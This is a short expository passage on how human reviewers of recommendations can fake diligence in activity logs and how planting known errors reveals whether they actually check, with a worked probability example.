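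Reviewers who know what the log measures can also fake diligence. They can open every file and wait before clicking, or reject one recommendation in twenty at random. Rejecting at that rate produces an average of ten rejections in 200, as many as the careful reviewer makes. Diligence is much harder to fake when errors are planted. If there were 15, a careful reviewer would catch seven or eight on average, while someone rejecting 5% of recommendations at random would have a 46% chance of catching none.
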